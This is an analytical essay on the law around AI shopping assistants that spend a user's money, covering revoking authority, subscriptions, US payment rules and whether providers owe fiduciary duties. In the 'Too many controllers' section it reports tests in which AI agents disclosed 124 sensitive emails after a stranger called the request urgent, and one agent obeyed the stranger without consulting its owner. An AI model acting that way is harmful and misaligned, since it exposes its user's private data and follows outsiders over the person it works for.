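Ending a shopping assistant's authority stops future purchases but leaves earlier ones in place. Suppose the teacher is tired of her assistant's choices and switches it off. Her mandate barred it from starting subscriptions, but she had approved two herself, and both would still be charged to her bank account.

| On the 10th | Does switching off the assistant end it? | What she still has to do |
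|---|---|---|
| $80 shoes, delivered on the 6th | No | Return them under the shop's terms, if she wants to |
| $130 of groceries, due on the 11th | No, the shop has accepted the order | Cancel with the shop before its cut-off |
| A lamp the assistant will buy if the price drops | Yes | Nothing |
| $18 coffee subscription, due on the 12th | No | Cancel with the seller at once |
| $30 pet-food subscription, due on the 20th | No | Cancel with the seller, and tell her bank by the 17th if she wants it to stop the payment |
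| Her card details, saved by two shops | No | Delete them at each shop |
| Her profile and purchase history | No | Download a copy, then ask the provider to delete it |

Revocation needs to take effect quickly. Loyal Agents' *Agent Fiduciary Contract v0.2*, a draft agreement from December 2025, gives the provider 60 seconds to end access after the user revokes it, but an order might still reach a shop in that time. In agency law, revocation takes effect once the agent has notice of it, and a shop that has no reason to know of the revocation can sometimes still hold the principal to the deal. The provider should therefore shut down the assistant and notify the shops it has been using.

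Fast revocation can stop the assistant from undoing its own purchases. It may be better able than the teacher to cancel the grocery order it placed, but after 60 seconds it has no authority to do so. The provider could let her either end all access or stop new purchases while giving the assistant a few days to cancel orders and arrange returns. To enforce the second option, the provider could remove the assistant's access to her money but keep its access to her orders.

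Stopping the subscriptions involves her bank as well as the sellers. Under Regulation E, the US federal rule on electronic payments from bank accounts, she can stop a regular payment by telling her bank at least three business days before it is due. She has missed that deadline by a day for the coffee subscription, so the bank may still try to stop the payment but doesn't have to. Stopping a payment also doesn't cancel the contract behind it, so the seller could still claim that she owes the money. Regulation E doesn't cover credit cards, and its stop-payment rule wouldn't cover the assistant's irregular purchases.

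She should tell the bank about the assistant in any case. Under Regulation E, when a customer has given someone her card or login, the bank can treat that person's payments as authorised until she notifies it that the person is no longer allowed to make them. It is unsettled how this rule applies to a company's software, but sending the bank a dated message is free.

Sellers have to make cancelling reasonably easy, although American law doesn't specify exactly how easy. The Federal Trade Commission's "click-to-cancel" rule would have made cancelling a subscription at least as simple as signing up, but a federal appeals court struck it down on procedural grounds in July 2025. The older Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act still requires a "simple" way to stop recurring charges but doesn't define the word, as Mondaq's *I'm Not Dead Yet* points out.

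The FTC began work on a new rule in March 2026. Complaints had risen from at least 33 a day in late 2020 to more than 90 a day in 2025 (Kelley Drye, *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking With New Questions, New Branding*, 2026). Meanwhile, the teacher's rights depend on where she lives. More than 30 states have their own laws on automatic renewals (Mondaq, *FTC's Negative Option Rule Revived*, 2026), and New York City decided in July to adopt click-to-cancel rules (Bode, *click to cancel*, 2026).

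Saved cards are easy to overlook. Shops that stored the teacher's card can charge it without the assistant, and replacing the card may not stop them, because card networks run services that send merchants updated details. A payment token can also keep working after the bank replaces the card behind it. ChatGPT Wallet's approval step reduces this risk. If an assistant has standing permission, the user needs one screen, preferably at her bank, that lists every company able to charge her and lets her block any of them.

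Finally, she can ask the provider to delete her data. In the EU, the provider normally has a month to answer, and in California a large company has 45 days. Both jurisdictions let companies keep some records, for example to meet legal obligations. Before asking, she should download her purchase history, because she will need it if she later finds a mistake. EU law also lets her take the data she has supplied, in a usable format, to a rival. Regulators read this right as excluding what a company has inferred about her, so she could move her receipts but perhaps not the assistant's conclusion that she prefers quiet appliances.

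The rules on access to bank data are less certain for Americans. A 2024 rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau would have let a company collect a customer's bank data for only one year at a time and required the company to stop if she withdrew consent. In October 2025, a court barred the bureau from enforcing the rule while the bureau reconsidered it. Until the rule is settled, the teacher's best protection is to disconnect the assistant at her bank as well as in the assistant's own app.

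### Approvals, summaries, alerts and expiry dates

Before she can cancel, the teacher has to notice that something is wrong. The Loyal Agents contract makes the user responsible for reviewing the assistant's actions from time to time, and how well that protects her depends on how often she does it. Suppose the assistant develops a fault that wastes $6 a day, and that she will spot it in the first report she reads. If reports come every T days and she reads each one with probability p, the average delay before she finds the fault is:

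T × (1/p − ½)

| Report | How many she reads | Average delay | Money wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | All | 15 days | $90 |
| Monthly | One in three | 75 days | $450 |
| Weekly | One in three | 17.5 days | $105 |
| Weekly | One in ten | 66.5 days | $399 |
| Daily | One in a hundred | 99.5 days | $597 |

More frequent reports help only if the client keeps reading a reasonable share of them. A weekly summary that fits on a phone screen would probably work better than a daily message or a thorough monthly statement.

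Approving each purchase lets the client catch mistakes before the money is spent. If the assistant made 40 purchases a month and she spent 30 seconds on each, approval would take her only 20 minutes. But after 39 sensible purchases, she may approve the 40th without looking. Approval works better for purchases that are rare, large or hard to undo, because she has a reason to pay attention to those.

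The evidence is strongest for alerts. In *Message received?* (2015), a paper for the FCA, Hunt, Kelly and Garavito studied British bank customers and found that annual summaries had no effect on overdraft charges, balances or switching. Customers who signed up for text alerts or a mobile banking app paid 5% to 8% less in unarranged overdraft charges, and those who signed up for both paid 24% less. Unlike an annual summary of charges already paid, an overdraft alert arrives while the customer can still act.

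An alert like the EU's 10% notice can miss a slow change. If the teacher's grocery bill rose by 2% a month, an alert for monthly jumps of more than 10% would never go off, but she would be paying 27% more after a year. The assistant should therefore also compare each month with the same month a year earlier. HSBC's experience in 2020 suggests combining alerts that share a cause, so that a general rise in food prices produces one message instead of twenty.

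An expiry date works even if the client reads nothing, because the authority ends unless she renews it. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, studied the effect of requiring a similar choice by looking at replacement payment cards. When a card changes, some subscriptions lapse unless the customer enters the new details, which forces her to decide whether she still wants them. Cancellations jumped in those months. Across ten popular services, the researchers estimated that inattention raised sellers' revenue by 14% to more than 200%.

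A provider that earns money from an assistant's purchases has a reason to prefer authority that never expires. Expiry can also harm the user, since a household that forgets to renew could run out of food or the dog's medicine. The assistant could ask the user to renew a month ahead and, if it got no answer, buy only essentials for a few more weeks. If the teacher had named her grandson as a second contact, the assistant could also ask him to check on her, because a user who ignores every message may be busy or ill.

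## Whether an AI provider owes fiduciary duties

Nobody can sue a shopping assistant, which has no legal personality and no money of its own. So if anyone owes the teacher loyalty and care when software spends her money, it has to be the provider, but whether the provider owes these duties is unsettled. The closest precedent is the robo-advisor, where a program also makes the decisions and a company is responsible for them.

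### The robo-advisor precedent

Critics once doubted that an automated service could be a fiduciary. In a 2015 paper, the lawyer Melanie Fein questioned whether robo-advisors gave personal advice or met a fiduciary's standard of care. The Massachusetts securities regulator went further in April 2016, saying that fully automated advisers "may be inherently unable" to carry out a fiduciary's obligations. It complained that they did little to investigate a client's circumstances, barely personalised their advice, and declined in their contracts to act in the client's best interest.

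The SEC took the other side in its 2019 interpretation, which holds robo-advisors to the same duty as any other adviser. The two disagreed largely because Massachusetts compared an online questionnaire with the full service of a human adviser, whereas the SEC looks at the job the adviser has agreed to do. A firm that offers only to run a portfolio of index funds needn't review the client's insurance, but it must run that portfolio in her best interest.

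The duty doesn't depend on registration, either, because the section of the Investment Advisers Act that the SEC relies on also covers advisers who are exempt from registering. If a provider's assistant picked funds for the teacher's savings in return for a fee, the provider could owe her a fiduciary duty even if it had never registered.

A client and an adviser can agree to limit the adviser's services, but the adviser still owes a fiduciary duty in providing the services that remain. In its 2018 draft, the SEC wrote that an adviser cannot "disclose or negotiate away" the duty. A committee of the American Bar Association objected that this cast doubt on ordinary agreements about which services an adviser provides. The final version allows such agreements but rules out a blanket waiver of all conflicts of interest or of any specific obligation under the Act.

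Under the same rule, a shopping provider could tell the teacher that its assistant buys groceries and doesn't compare energy tariffs, but it could not disclaim all duty to the person paying for the groceries.

### Entering a recognised category

*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) explains that a person can become a fiduciary either by entering a recognised legal category, such as trustee or agent, or because of how a particular relationship works in practice.

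The provider of a shopping assistant isn't an investment adviser, because groceries aren't securities. It isn't a trustee unless it holds the user's money in trust. That leaves agency as a possible source of fiduciary duties. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes the definition in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, under which the principal must show that she wants the agent to act on her behalf and subject to her control, and the agent must agree to do so.

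The teacher meets her half of the definition when she sets a budget and switches the assistant on. She can set limits and end the arrangement, which is roughly what a portfolio manager's client can do. Her control is incomplete because she can't inspect the model or stop the provider from updating it, but a lawyer is still a client's agent even though the client can't inspect the lawyer's reasoning.

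The provider's agreement is harder to establish. The provider could say that it only supplied a tool. A comment in the Restatement gives this some support, because it treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. On that view, the teacher uses the assistant much as she uses a calculator, and the provider owes her the duties any manufacturer owes a customer.

However, an assistant's provider usually runs the model on its own computers, writes the instructions the model follows, and can change which shops it prefers at any time. A calculator's maker can't change how the calculator adds after selling it. Because the provider is also using the assistant, it looks more like a company performing a service, which is how American regulators treat a robo-advisor.

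### Undertaking to act for someone

The second route depends on what the provider leads users to expect. Lange argues that the provider must have undertaken, openly or by implication, to act in the user's interest, and that the user must reasonably rely on this. In Lange's view, control over someone's important interests isn't enough by itself, because employers have it over their employees and aren't their fiduciaries.

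Lange finds the undertaking in the product's design, because an assistant built to give advice or support presents itself as acting for the user and invites her to depend on it. He judges the strength of the undertaking by what the system is for, how much personal information it invites, and how long the provider expects people to keep using it. All three would indicate a strong undertaking for a general-purpose assistant that someone has used for months, with custom instructions and stored personal details.

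Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, proposes that courts similarly examine how the system is marketed and designed, what it tells users about itself, and how they actually rely on it. He adds that what the software tells users can itself create the duty. Suppose a provider advertises its assistant as a convenient way to reorder groceries, but the assistant keeps telling the teacher, "I'll always get you the best deal." If she reasonably stops comparing prices as a result, Marks would hold the company that deployed the assistant responsible for the trust it created. A provider would then need to test what its assistant promises as carefully as it checks its advertisements.

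English law also treats the undertaking as central. In *Bristol and West Building Society v Mothew* (1998), the Court of Appeal described a fiduciary as someone who has undertaken to act for another in circumstances that create a relationship of trust and confidence. But American courts are usually slow to find a fiduciary relationship between a business and its customer. A shop assistant who tells a customer that a product is perfect for them does not become the customer's fiduciary, and courts will need some way to distinguish an attentive chatbot from the shop assistant.

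The table applies both tests to five services. Only the first row describes settled law, and the others are predictions.

| Service | Recognised category | Undertaking and reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Robo-advisor | Yes, as an investment adviser | Not needed |
| Search tool that ranks headphones | Probably not, since it does nothing in the user's name | Weak, unless the provider sells it as a personal adviser |
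| A shop's own assistant | Probably not, since it acts for the shop | Weak, unless it claims to be on the buyer's side |
| Assistant that prepares a basket for approval | Arguable, for finding the goods and placing the order | Moderate, and stronger if she has used it for months |
| Assistant with $1,200 a month to spend | Strong, if selling the service counts as agreeing to act | Strong, because she no longer makes the choices herself |

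Requiring approval before each purchase doesn't settle the fourth row. An estate agent who finds a house for a buyer is still an agent, even though the buyer makes the final decision.

### What the provider would owe

Lange derives duties of loyalty, care, good faith and candour from the provider's control. All four apply once a service crosses the threshold, but they are stricter for a companion app than for a productivity tool. Good faith and candour add to the conditions that govern the teacher's portfolio manager, because a provider can replace an AI assistant overnight with a different one under the same name, which doesn't happen with her manager.

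Good faith limits the reasons for which a provider may change the system, and candour requires it to tell users about important changes. If an update moved the assistant from the cheapest acceptable brand to better-known ones, Lange would have the provider announce this a reasonable time before it took effect and explain it in terms that matter to users. The provider would also record why it made the change, so that an outsider could later check whether brand owners had paid for it.

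Lange's duty of loyalty is stricter than the SEC's, which often accepts disclosure and consent. He says the provider must eliminate the conflict where it can and otherwise neutralise it, for example by separating the staff who seek revenue from those who shape the assistant's behaviour. If neither works, it must stop the conflicted activity. He treats the conflict as a breach even if no user loses money.

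Lange writes about how companies should organise themselves and doesn't claim that users could sue over a missing audit trail. But Marks thinks courts can already act without new legislation, because they have long decided whether unfamiliar relationships were fiduciary. He would limit the duties to the tasks the system took on, so a company that offers a medical chatbot wouldn't owe everything a doctor owes, and a grocery assistant's provider wouldn't have to manage the teacher's debts.

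### What providers' terms say

Providers' contracts do little to support these arguments. Greenwood sorts terms of service into four kinds: those in which the provider denies being an agent, those that shift risk to the user without mentioning agency, those that do neither, and those in which the provider accepts defined duties. In April 2026, the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok were all of the second kind. Paying for a better plan generally gave users more access and capacity but did not change this.

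OpenAI's services agreement for businesses stated that OpenAI and the customer "are not legal partners or agents but are independent contractors", according to Greenwood. The ChatGPT consumer terms that took effect in January 2026 didn't contain that sentence. Google's terms stated that users should not rely on its services for medical, legal, financial or other professional advice.

Greenwood believes such terms remove the most natural basis for fiduciary duty, because the usual duties don't arise without an agency relationship. That may overstate the terms' effect, since under the Restatement the parties' label doesn't decide whether a relationship is agency. Even calling someone an independent contractor doesn't rule out agency, as lawyers and estate agents are often both contractors and agents. Lange and Marks both argue that a company shouldn't be able to use the small print to disclaim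 the trust its product invites.

The terms could still hurt the teacher's case on the second route, where her reliance has to be reasonable. A warning on every checkout screen that the assistant favours certain shops would make it harder for her to claim she trusted it to be neutral. A sentence on page 14 of a contract she accepted two years earlier should weaken her case much less.

Some software companies agree to act as their customers' agents for limited purposes because the customers need it. In *United States v. Kovel* (1961), a federal appeals court held that a client's confidential talks with her lawyer could stay protected when an accountant joined them to help the lawyer advise her. Greenwood reports that legal software companies now often contract to act as a law firm's confidential agent, so that using their product doesn't destroy that protection. In 2026, a New York federal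 court ruled that material a defendant had prepared for his case wasn't protected, where he had used the public version of Claude by himself and without such an arrangement.

A company that builds a shopping assistant on someone else's model could make a similar promise in its own contract. It might accept duties of loyalty and care for purchases under $150, keep a log, and ask before making any larger purchase. This would give the teacher a clear right without a court having to decide whether she had a fiduciary. But she would get only the protection the company chose to offer, and it would probably offer the least on purchases that earn the largest commissions.

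### The objection from social networks

Lawyers had a similar argument about Facebook and Google a decade ago. Jack Balkin, a Yale law professor, proposed treating companies that gather large amounts of personal data as "information fiduciaries". The idea drew a lot of academic attention, but Marks says it never took hold in law.

Lina Khan and David Pozen wrote the best-known critique, *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They argued that a company that depends on targeted advertising has a permanent conflict with its users, and that its directors already owe duties to shareholders who profit from that conflict. They also doubted that anyone could enforce a vague duty across billions of users. Finally, they worried that a respectable label would draw political attention away from stronger measures, such as breaking up dominant companies or banning their worst practices.

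Balkin replied that directors' duties to shareholders don't entitle a company to break the law, so a legal duty to users would come first. Investment management supports his argument. Large listed investment managers have shareholders who want higher fees and clients who want lower ones, yet they owe their clients a fiduciary duty. They also serve millions of people, and their clients sometimes compete for the same scarce investment, much as two users' assistants might compete for the last pair of concert tickets. When that happens, the firm must have a fair method for dividing the investment among clients and must tell them what the method is.

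Marks accepts that the old proposal failed, but he thinks it failed because social networks lack three features that fiduciary law needs: a defined purpose on the user's behalf, real delegation by the user, and the kind of dependence a client has on an adviser. He thinks AI systems sold as advisers, agents and companions do have these features. A spending assistant fits his account especially well, because a user who tells it to "buy the groceries for under $600" sets a purpose, delegates a task and is exposed if the assistant does it badly.

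Despite the difference in function, Khan and Pozen's first objection applies fully to a provider that earns most of its money from sellers. Schwab's robo-advisor shows that a fiduciary duty won't prevent this problem by itself. Schwab owed its clients that duty throughout the years in which it misled them about the cost of their cash, though the duty did give the SEC grounds to bring a case.

### Too many controllers

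In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues warn that the word "agent" encourages people to trust the technology more than they should. People expect a human agent to act in their interest, keep their secrets and report honestly, and they may expect the same of software. The researchers argue that software can't perform those duties.

Part of their case is that the agent would be hard to identify. One company may train the model, a second may host it, and a third may build it into a shopping app, while shops and websites supply text that the model reads. The user has no contract with most of them. Agency law normally involves an identifiable principal and agent, but here several companies shape each decision.

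The other part concerns behaviour. A human agent usually betrays a client for money or convenience, but an AI system can do so without a motive, because it can't reliably tell its user's instructions from other text it reads. Cheong and colleagues cite tests by another team in which AI agents disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal information after a stranger described the request as urgent. In one case, an agent recognised that it should consult its owner before obeying someone else, but obeyed without doing so.

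These are good reasons not to trust the software as one would trust a lawyer, but weaker reasons to conclude that nobody owes the duty. Massachusetts argued much the same about robo-advisors, and the SEC responded by placing the obligation on the firm. If a provider can't stop strangers from directing its assistant, it shouldn't offer to run people's spending, just as a trustee who can't read a balance sheet shouldn't accept a trust full of small companies.

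The problem of several controllers is more serious. A robo-advisor's client can normally identify one adviser, but a shopping assistant's user might have to choose among four companies. Lange would make each duty follow control, so whoever sets the training goals would owe loyalty in setting them, and whoever monitors the service would owe care in monitoring it. That is fair in principle but would leave the teacher trying to find out which company did what. Under a simpler rule, the company that sells her the service would answer to her for all of it and could then recover from its suppliers. Cheong and colleagues also want the law to divide responsibility along this supply chain, and want technical records that would let someone trace a failure.

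Kolt uses agency law more cautiously than Marks uses fiduciary law. He uses agency law and the economics of delegation to identify problems. In his example, a user gives an AI agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. Agency law helps identify the right questions, such as whether the agent may use any website it likes, when it must report, and whether it may pass work to other agents. Kolt doubts that the traditional remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on systems that act very fast and make decisions that people can't interpret. Those remedies can still work on the teacher's provider, though, because it is a company with revenue and a reputation.

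### Duties as contract terms

Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, American law-and-economics scholars, argued in *Contract and Fiduciary Duty* (1993) that fiduciary duties are the terms the parties would have agreed to if they could have bargained over everything at no cost, and that these duties have no special moral basis. Courts supply the terms because writing them all down is impractical.

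Their test applies to commissions. Suppose a provider earns $24 a month by steering the teacher towards shops that pay it, and this raises her bills by $36. If she paid the provider $30 a month to stop, she would save $6 and it would earn $6 more. Parties who knew these numbers would therefore agree to a loyal service. If steering cost her only $10, no payment would leave both better off, and she might sensibly accept the steering in return for a free assistant. The trustee's rule on unauthorised profits would then be stricter than the terms they would have agreed to.

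If the duties are only default terms, it seems to follow that people can agree to drop them. Delaware lets members of a limited liability company remove fiduciary duties by contract, though not the basic duty of good faith and fair dealing. By contrast, the SEC bars general waivers. Lange doesn't try to settle the theoretical dispute and says only that a fiduciary owes more than the terms the parties actually agreed to.

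For household users, the dispute matters less than it first appears. The teacher can't estimate the $36 and didn't bargain over the provider's terms, so her contract is poor evidence of what she would have agreed to with full information. Easterbrook and Fischel's own test therefore supports a strong default duty of loyalty to consumers, with exceptions only for specific payments that the provider explains in dollars.

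### The British boundary

Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, already faces the question of who protects people who take financial advice from a chatbot. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study for the FCA's board, found that general-purpose AI tools can give personal recommendations that look like financial advice while staying outside financial regulation. British rules apply to particular activities that a firm carries on by way of business, which include making personal recommendations about investments but not giving general information.

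A chatbot can cross that line within one conversation. *When The Chatbot Becomes The Adviser* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Hassans, describes a chatbot that explains what a tax-free savings account is, sets out the options, and then says what it would do in the user's position. If an authorised firm gave the last answer, it could well be regulated advice, which comes with suitability checks, records and a route to redress.

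Around 26% of UK consumers trust tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, according to Mills, and one in five adults are open to letting AI make decisions for them. The research for the review included a survey of more than 5,000 consumers (FCA, 2026). Only 40% of consumers realise they have no recourse after acting on such advice, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026).

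Mills recommended that the FCA review how people use these tools, and what harm follows, within three to six months of his July report, before deciding whether to change its guidance, ask the government to move the boundary, or leave things as they are. Hassans argues that regulating every general-purpose model would be unworkable and would probably lead the models to refuse questions about money, which would hurt people who can't afford an adviser.

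The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told MPs on 13 October that the regulator wasn't yet seeking new powers over AI. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that he thought the boundary might eventually have to move but called this a question for society and Parliament. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the guidance the FCA published six days later created no new regulatory expectations for firms.

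The FCA has also asked AI providers for clear and consistent disclaimers. These would help the 60% who don't know whether they are protected understand that they aren't, but would not give them any protection. Disclaimers might also weaken users' legal position, because a prominent notice that nobody is responsible for the advice gives the provider a good argument that relying on it was unreasonable.

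Even a wider regulatory boundary would do little to cover the teacher's shopping. Starting a payment from her bank account can be a regulated service in Britain, but choosing her washing powder isn't a financial activity. Mills recommends a framework for financial agents with verifiable mandates, limits, revocation and clear liability. He also considers an economy-wide version, which could cover a grocery assistant, but says it might exceed the FCA's powers or capacity.

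### American rules and proposals

American financial regulators have mostly applied existing duties to new software. FINRA reminded brokerage firms in June 2024 that its rules are technology-neutral and still apply when a firm uses generative AI. In a report for 2026, it warned them that AI agents might act beyond the authority a user intended. Both statements concern the firms FINRA oversees, so they don't apply to a shopping provider that isn't a broker.

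In 2023, the SEC proposed a stricter rule that would have required brokers and advisers who use predictive software with investors to eliminate any conflict that put the firm's interests first, or neutralise its effect. Disclosure alone would not have been enough, which is close to Lange's position. Firms objected that the definition of the technology was broad enough to cover ordinary spreadsheets, and the SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

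A broader duty would need legislation or a willing court. Senator Brian Schatz introduced the Data Care Act in 2018 and again in 2023, but Congress passed neither version. The bill would have imposed duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality on online services. Its duty of loyalty would have barred a company from using people's personal data to benefit itself at their expense, if this caused foreseeable and material harm or would be unexpected and highly offensive. That wording suits social networks better than AI assistants that spend money, because a provider could send every user to the same overpriced shop in return for commission without using any personal data.

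## Who bears the loss when the delegate gets it wrong

If a court held that the provider was the teacher's fiduciary, she could claim more than a refund. A court can order a trustee or agent who breaches his duties to compensate for a loss, hand over a profit, or undo a transaction.

### Loss, profit and cancellation

Under the Uniform Trust Code, a trustee who breaches the trust must restore the trust's property to the value it would have had without the breach. Suppose a trustee buys $50,000 of shares in his brother's company, which the trust document forbids, and they fall to $30,000. If the money would have grown to $54,000 in permitted investments, he owes the trust $24,000, which covers the $20,000 loss and the $4,000 of missed growth.

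A delegate who breaches his duty owes only the loss that the breach caused. In *AIB Group v Mark Redler* (2014), a bank lent £3.3 million on condition that its solicitors first clear the borrowers' earlier mortgage. The solicitors left part of that mortgage unpaid and released the money. When the borrowers defaulted and the house sold for much less than the loan, the bank claimed about £2.5 million. The UK Supreme Court awarded about £273,000, because the bank would have lost the rest even if the solicitors had done their job.

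As in *Keech v Sandford*, a fiduciary may also have to hand over a profit that cost the principal nothing. In *Boardman v Phipps* (1966), a trust's solicitor and one of its beneficiaries bought shares in a company the trust partly owned, using information they had gained while representing the trust. They acted honestly, and the trust made money on its own shares. The House of Lords still made them give up their profit, less an allowance for their work. An agent can also forfeit the pay he earned while he was disloyal.

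A principal can also cancel a deal that a fiduciary secretly made with himself. If an assistant bound by this rule bought the teacher a dishwasher from the provider's own shop without telling her, she could return it for a full refund. She usually couldn't force a refund from an independent shop that had no reason to suspect a breach.

In *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors v. Lewis* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that clients of investment advisers can't sue for damages under the federal Investment Advisers Act, although they can ask a court to cancel the advisory contract and return their fees. To recover investment losses, a client generally needs a claim under state law, which she often has to take to arbitration.

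### Clauses that excuse the delegate

James Farr, the trustee who neglected Cappy Marsman for 12 years, paid nothing because a clause in the will excused him. English law allows similar clauses. In *Armitage v Nurse* (1997), a trust document excused the trustees from liability for any loss not caused by their "actual fraud". The Court of Appeal held that this protected them even if they had been grossly negligent. Lord Justice Millett said that the irreducible core of a trustee's duties was only to act honestly and in good faith for the beneficiaries.

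The Uniform Trust Code is slightly stricter. A clause can't excuse a trustee who acts in bad faith or with reckless indifference, and a clause the trustee drafted is invalid unless he shows that it was fair and that he adequately explained it to the person creating the trust.

The SEC is even stricter with advisers to ordinary savers. It sees "few (if any) circumstances" in which these advisers may use a clause that purports to excuse them from claims the client cannot waive. It reasons that such a clause is likely to mislead clients into not using their rights, even if the contract says elsewhere that they keep them. In 2022 it fined Comprehensive Capital Management $50,000 over a clause like this.

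AI companies have broadly limited their liability. OpenAI's US consumer terms of December 2024 capped its total liability at the greater of $100 or what the user had paid for the service in the previous year. Someone paying $20 a month could recover at most $240, however much the assistant had wasted. An investment adviser who put the same cap in an agreement with a teacher would risk an SEC case.

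### A defendant who can pay

Winning a claim is little use if the delegate has no money. In 2018 the SEC asked whether advisers should have to meet financial requirements, such as carrying a fidelity bond, which insures against dishonest staff. It was still considering the replies when it published its interpretation a year later.

Compensation schemes cover some failures. If an American brokerage collapses and customers' assets are missing, the Securities Investor Protection Corporation replaces up to $500,000 for each customer, including up to $250,000 in cash, but it doesn't cover losses from bad advice. British consumers can complain about a regulated firm to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free, and it can order the firm to pay more than £400,000. If the firm has failed, a separate scheme pays up to £85,000 on most investment claims. Neither British body would help someone whose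 assistant bought the wrong washing powder, because buying household goods for someone isn't a financial service.

A small provider would need insurance, since one faulty update can affect every user on the same day. If 200,000 people each lost $50, it would owe $10 million. An insurer can usually expect that most of the human advisers it covers won't make the same mistake at once, but it can't assume that about copies of one program.

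### Debit cards and bank transfers

Most people whose assistant misspends their money will start by calling their bank. In the United States, Regulation E limits how much a consumer can lose to unauthorized payments from her bank account. Mondaq's *The Next AI Frontier* puts the usual limit for debit cards at $500. The limit is $50 if she reports a lost card within two business days of discovering the loss, but she can lose more if she ignores unauthorized payments on her statement for over 60 days.

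These limits apply only if the payment was unauthorized. Under the definition reproduced in BankersOnline's *Part 1005*, this means that someone other than the consumer made the payment without actual authority and that she got no benefit from it. The definition excludes payments made by someone she gave her card or login to. Until she tells the bank to stop that person's payments, she is "fully liable" for them, even if the person exceeds the authority she gave, according to CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, the US consumer finance regulator's official interpretation.

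Lawyers disagree about how this applies to software. Suppose the teacher gives an assistant her debit card and tells it to spend $60 on groceries, but it spends $600. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's analysis, concludes that the law presumes she authorized the payment, because she supplied the card. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) is only slightly more cautious, warning that consumers "may be liable for mistakes their agents make".

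Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, warns banks that they could end up paying. Regulation E covers "incorrect" transfers as well as unauthorized ones, and access obtained by fraud counts as unauthorized. A customer might argue that the assistant's maker tricked her into handing over her card by promising that the assistant would follow her instructions. But Lande raises these as open questions, and he notes that the customer would have to show she received no benefit, which would be hard for the teacher because she has the $600 of food.

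The teacher could also argue that the official interpretation does not cover software. It refers to a "person" who exceeds his authority, and CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* defines a person as a human being or an organization. A bank could reply that she gave her card to the provider, which is an organization, or that the assistant is only a tool and she made the payment herself, and either answer would leave her with the loss.

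Goodwin's reading therefore seems stronger for an honest mistake, while Lande's is more persuasive if the provider lied about what the assistant does. If a thief steals the teacher's card details from the provider, his payments should be unauthorized under either reading, because she never gave him access.

### What the banks' new terms can do

Several American banks rewrote their terms in late 2026, mostly to deal with assistants that log in to customers' accounts. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* describes a JPMorgan Chase agreement, effective in January 2027, under which a customer who gives an AI agent access authorizes everything it does. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) states that the bank may treat an AI tool's requests as if the customer had made them directly.

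Wells Fargo also expects customers to withdraw an agent's access in time, keep proof that they did, and show it on request, according to Realtid's *Bankerna*, a Swedish report on the terms. A bank has some reason to ask for proof, because customers can withdraw access in an app it can't see. But under Regulation E, the customer's liability depends on whether she notified the bank. If the teacher had told Wells Fargo to refuse payments from her assistant, the bank would have a weak case for making her bear the loss just because she hadn't kept a screenshot of the withdrawal.

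Citi's terms go further and hold customers responsible even if someone hacks the AI tool, Realtid reports. The terms don't apply to Citi's own AI tools, according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*. The term on hacking may not be enforceable, because a consumer can't waive her protection under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which Regulation E implements. The regulation's official interpretation says that even writing a PIN on the card doesn't increase her liability. A customer who reads only the bank's terms may still conclude that she has no claim, and the SEC worries that advisers' clauses have the same effect.

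### Credit cards

Regulation Z, the equivalent rule for credit cards, caps a cardholder's loss from unauthorized use at $50. It defines authority more broadly than Regulation E, treating a payment as authorized if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Goodwin says this arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. A shop that sees a valid card and an ordinary order has no reason to know that the teacher wanted to spend less.

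Cardholders get more help from a separate right to dispute charges for goods or services they didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. The teacher would have to write to the card issuer within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge. She should win if the shop sent brown shoes after the assistant ordered black ones, but if the assistant ordered brown shoes by mistake, the shop has delivered what it agreed to.

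She can also raise against the issuer most claims she has against the shop, but she must first try to settle with the shop, and the purchase must exceed $50. She can withhold only what she still owes on it. The sale must usually have taken place in her home state or within 100 miles of her address, and it isn't always clear where an online sale takes place.

When a dispute succeeds, the shop usually pays, because the issuer recovers the money from it through a chargeback. Customers who simply regret a purchase may therefore describe it as undelivered or unaccepted, according to the full version of Goodwin's article on Mondaq. Large shops can make the agent's provider bear this risk by contract, but small ones rarely have the bargaining power.

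An assistant's choice of payment method can affect how much its user recovers. The card networks promise zero liability for unauthorized payments and offer dispute rights beyond those the law requires. They fund these protections partly through fees on shops. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents looking for lower prices may use newer payment methods, such as stablecoins, that lack them. An assistant that paid this way to get 2% off $2,400 of plane tickets would save $48 but might give up the right to dispute the whole purchase.

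### Wires and business payments

State law governs most business payments and wires in the United States, through Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code. A bank and its customer can agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure, such as a code and a call back. If the bank follows it in good faith, the customer is generally responsible for the payment even if nobody authorized it. She can avoid this by proving that the order came from an outsider who didn't get access through her own staff or systems. If a coffee shop's purchasing agent wires $8,000 to the wrong supplier using the agreed codes, the shop will normally bear the loss.

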